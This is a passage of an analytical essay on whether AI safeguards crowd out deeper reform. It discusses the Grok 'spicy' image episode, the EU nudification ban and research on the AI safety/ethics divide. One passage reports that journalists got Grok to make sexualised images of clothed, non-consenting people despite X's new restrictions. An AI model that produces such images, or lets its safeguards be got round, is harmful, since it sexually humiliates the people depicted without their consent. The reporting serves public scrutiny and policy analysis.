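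The strongest objections came from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had overseen regulation in the Obama administration. Sunstein (2023) argued that there was "no empirical support" for the claim that helping individuals makes systemic reform less likely. His reply to Chater and Loewenstein, *The real world of policymaking*, dismisses the surveys as "unreliable non-evidence". He had worked on more than 2,000 regulations and knew of no case in which a measure aimed at individuals had stopped a systemic one. He thought that, if anything, a mild measure alerts officials to a problem and builds support for a stronger one. He also doubted that BP's calculator could be blamed for the absence of a carbon tax in America.

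Sunstein is right that the surveys don't show an effect on legislation. But his own experience can't settle whether there is one either, because an official never sees the proposals that nobody drafted. Chater and Loewenstein answered his charge of a "conspiracy theory" by noting that economists and political scientists of every persuasion expect companies to defend their interests.

Other replies were more conciliatory. In *Expectations, opportunities, and awareness*, Newell, Vigouroux and Greenwell (2023) called the evidence for crowding out limited and argued that chances for systemic reform are rare, so smaller measures can help prepare for them. Cherry and Kallbekken (2023) thought that measures for individuals could make systemic policies more feasible and more effective, especially if governments designed both together. The psychologists Jiaying Zhao and Frances Chen cited England's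 charge for plastic bags, after which public support grew for charges on other plastic waste.

Studies of environmental behaviour in general give mixed evidence of crowding out. In an experiment in Japan, households that had to list what they did to save energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. One review found a small negative effect on support for policies, while another found no consistent effect on behaviour or intentions. Crowding out can therefore happen under particular conditions, above all when people overrate the milder remedy. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues have since proposed, in *Costly Distractions*, that limited attention is part of the cause, because public debate about personal habits leaves less attention for debate about laws.

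### Nobody has run the experiment for AI safeguards

No published study appears to have tested whether hearing about an AI safeguard makes people less willing to support deeper reform. The nearest evidence comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 people, in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about an AI catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI. But the results may not apply to safeguard announcements, which are meant to reduce alarm rather than raise it.

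The missing experiment would be cheap. Researchers could ask three groups whether banks and AI companies should have to compensate victims of fraud. The first group would get no other information, the second would first be told that chatbots now refuse to write scam emails, and the third would also be told how often the refusals fail. If support were 60 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second, about 390 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The third group's answers would show whether openness about the safeguard's limits removes the effect, as similar openness did for the carbon tax.

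A refusal also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between individuals and systems. Chater and Loewenstein observe that a ban on displaying cigarettes is a nudge for smokers, who can still buy them, but a binding rule for shopkeepers. A chatbot's refusal is a rule that users can't vote on or easily change, but it is a voluntary practice for the company, which can drop it whenever a rival gains customers by being more permissive. The closest counterpart to BP's calculator is therefore a policy that tells users to behave and punishes those who don't, while leaving the product unchanged.

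Voluntary safeguards have sometimes made reform easier. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Several were already doing so, and Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would make the practice compulsory. As Sunstein would predict, legislators found it easier to require something that companies had shown to be possible. But this is one law about one kind of risk, and it required little of those companies beyond what they were already doing.

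### How Grok made undressing people easy

Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and built it into X, the social network he also owns. In August 2025 xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. In late December it gave X users a button to alter any photograph on the site without asking the person who posted it. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly beneath the original.

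Hughes and colleagues describe the model as explicitly promoted for making sexualised content with very few restrictions. Musk advertised the new feature, and on 31 December he shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. According to The New York Times, Grok's account on X posted roughly 300,000 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

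The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images over a slightly longer period of 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its estimate is higher than the newspaper's partly because it also counted men and children. Neither estimate measures how many of the images depicted real people who had not agreed, and some were jokes or pictures that people had requested of themselves. But if only a tenth of the newspaper's figure were images of women who had not agreed, that would be 180,000 in nine days.

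X first warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 it restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, and the number of images dropped sharply. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said it had stopped the account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

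The changes only partly worked. Reuters journalists later gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues, all clothed, and told it that the people pictured had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests. Rival chatbots refused the same requests, so the necessary safeguards evidently existed.

Regulators responded faster than they usually do. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in the second week of January. Ofcom, which regulates online services in Britain, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. French police searched X's offices in Paris in early February. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because Britain's online safety law does not cover every chatbot.

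### When the developer is part of the cause

The warning to users treated the episode as misconduct by individuals. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that this approach "treats the symptom rather than the cause". Rules for social networks are based on the assumption that users create harmful material and the network only carries it, so the network's job is to delete posts and punish the people who wrote them. But Grok made the pictures itself, and deleting one left it able to make more, so moderators' work grew with the volume of abuse.

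The article compares this with product liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a dangerous design even though a customer chose how to use the product. It also explains that blocking by country was a poor remedy because the block depends on the user's location rather than on who appears in the image. A user in a permissive country can still make a fake nude of a woman in Britain, and people in Britain can see it within minutes.

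The timing supports the charge against the developer. Between Christmas and New Year, the tool, its price and the publicity around it changed within days, but millions of people did not suddenly acquire a wish to humiliate women. Users' motives alone therefore cannot explain a fourteenfold rise in images. The users are still responsible for what they asked for, and some of them, like other makers of sexual deepfakes, wanted to hurt or control someone.

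This also makes it harder to separate safeguards from root causes. The safeguard was missing because of a decision inside a company, and treating the root cause would mean changing the incentives behind that decision. A company that gains attention or subscriptions from a permissive product, and pays nothing to the people in the pictures, has little reason to restrict it.

Just Security suggests that regulators might treat other capabilities as defects in the same way, including writing malware or imitating a particular person. Those cases are harder because people who defend computers need some of the same abilities. Regulators could also act quickly on Grok because most countries already condemned the harm.

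### A law that compels safeguards

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. Legislators added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

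No safeguard can fix an app whose only purpose is to undress people in images, so its maker has to withdraw it. But a general image generator has many lawful uses. The European Parliament's negotiating position of March 2026 exempted systems with effective measures to prevent users from making such images. Under such a rule, the maker of a general generator can stay in the European market by building refusals and filters that work.

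A legislature changes the institutions around AI when it requires companies to install a technical safeguard. The reform depends on the safeguard because a prohibition alone doesn't stop a generator from producing an image. The requirement also means that a company can no longer drop the safeguard to attract customers. A ban on all providers in a market is closer than one company's policy to Germany's rule on steering locks, which covered every car.

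The ban leaves gaps. The AI Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead. A separate EU directive gives governments until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce such images and publish them. The ban also cannot delete open-weight generators that people have already downloaded. It can make such generators harder to find and less profitable to package as apps, which would matter most to people who would never install a generator on their own.

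The Digital Omnibus contains the ban but also postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028 according to the National Law Review. The ban can't have crowded out those duties by causing the delay, because the Commission had proposed one in November 2025, before the Grok scandal began. It is harder to know whether the ban made the delay easier for reluctant politicians to accept, though records of the negotiations or interviews with participants might show this.

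### How far two research communities agree

Arguments about safeguards and reform often divide AI safety researchers from AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers tend to work on what models can do and how to control them, while ethics researchers study issues such as discrimination, accountability and harm to people today. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field, to see where the two overlap.

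An AI model read papers on technical safeguards and on root causes, and scored how seriously each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. About 95 percent scored low on both. Only 163 papers scored higher on at least one, and 32 of these mainly attacked the other field or rejected its approach.

A second AI model then sorted the arguments in the 163 papers into 15 themes. One of the most common was "Technical protection is conditional, not sufficient", which appeared in 112 papers, or 69 percent. It appeared in 66 percent of the papers that tried to connect the fields and 63 percent of those that confronted the other side. Papers from both fields attached conditions or objections to this theme more often than to any other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields agree that technical safeguards work only under certain conditions, but disagree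 about what those conditions are.

This finding is weaker than a consensus of 3,555 papers. The 163 papers are unusual because they pay attention to the other field, and nobody checked the model's sorting of their arguments against an independent reading. The theme also covers far more than misuse, including whether a system is reliable enough for its job. The finding still suggests that few researchers who have considered both views fit the familiar picture of engineers who trust filters and social critics who dismiss them.

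The disagreement about conditions often arises because a safeguard for one purpose interferes with another. One of the papers warns that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, so a filter that makes a chatbot safer on average may serve some users worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for systematic studies of such conflicts and whom they harm. Only about four of the 163 papers made interactions between safeguards a central subject.
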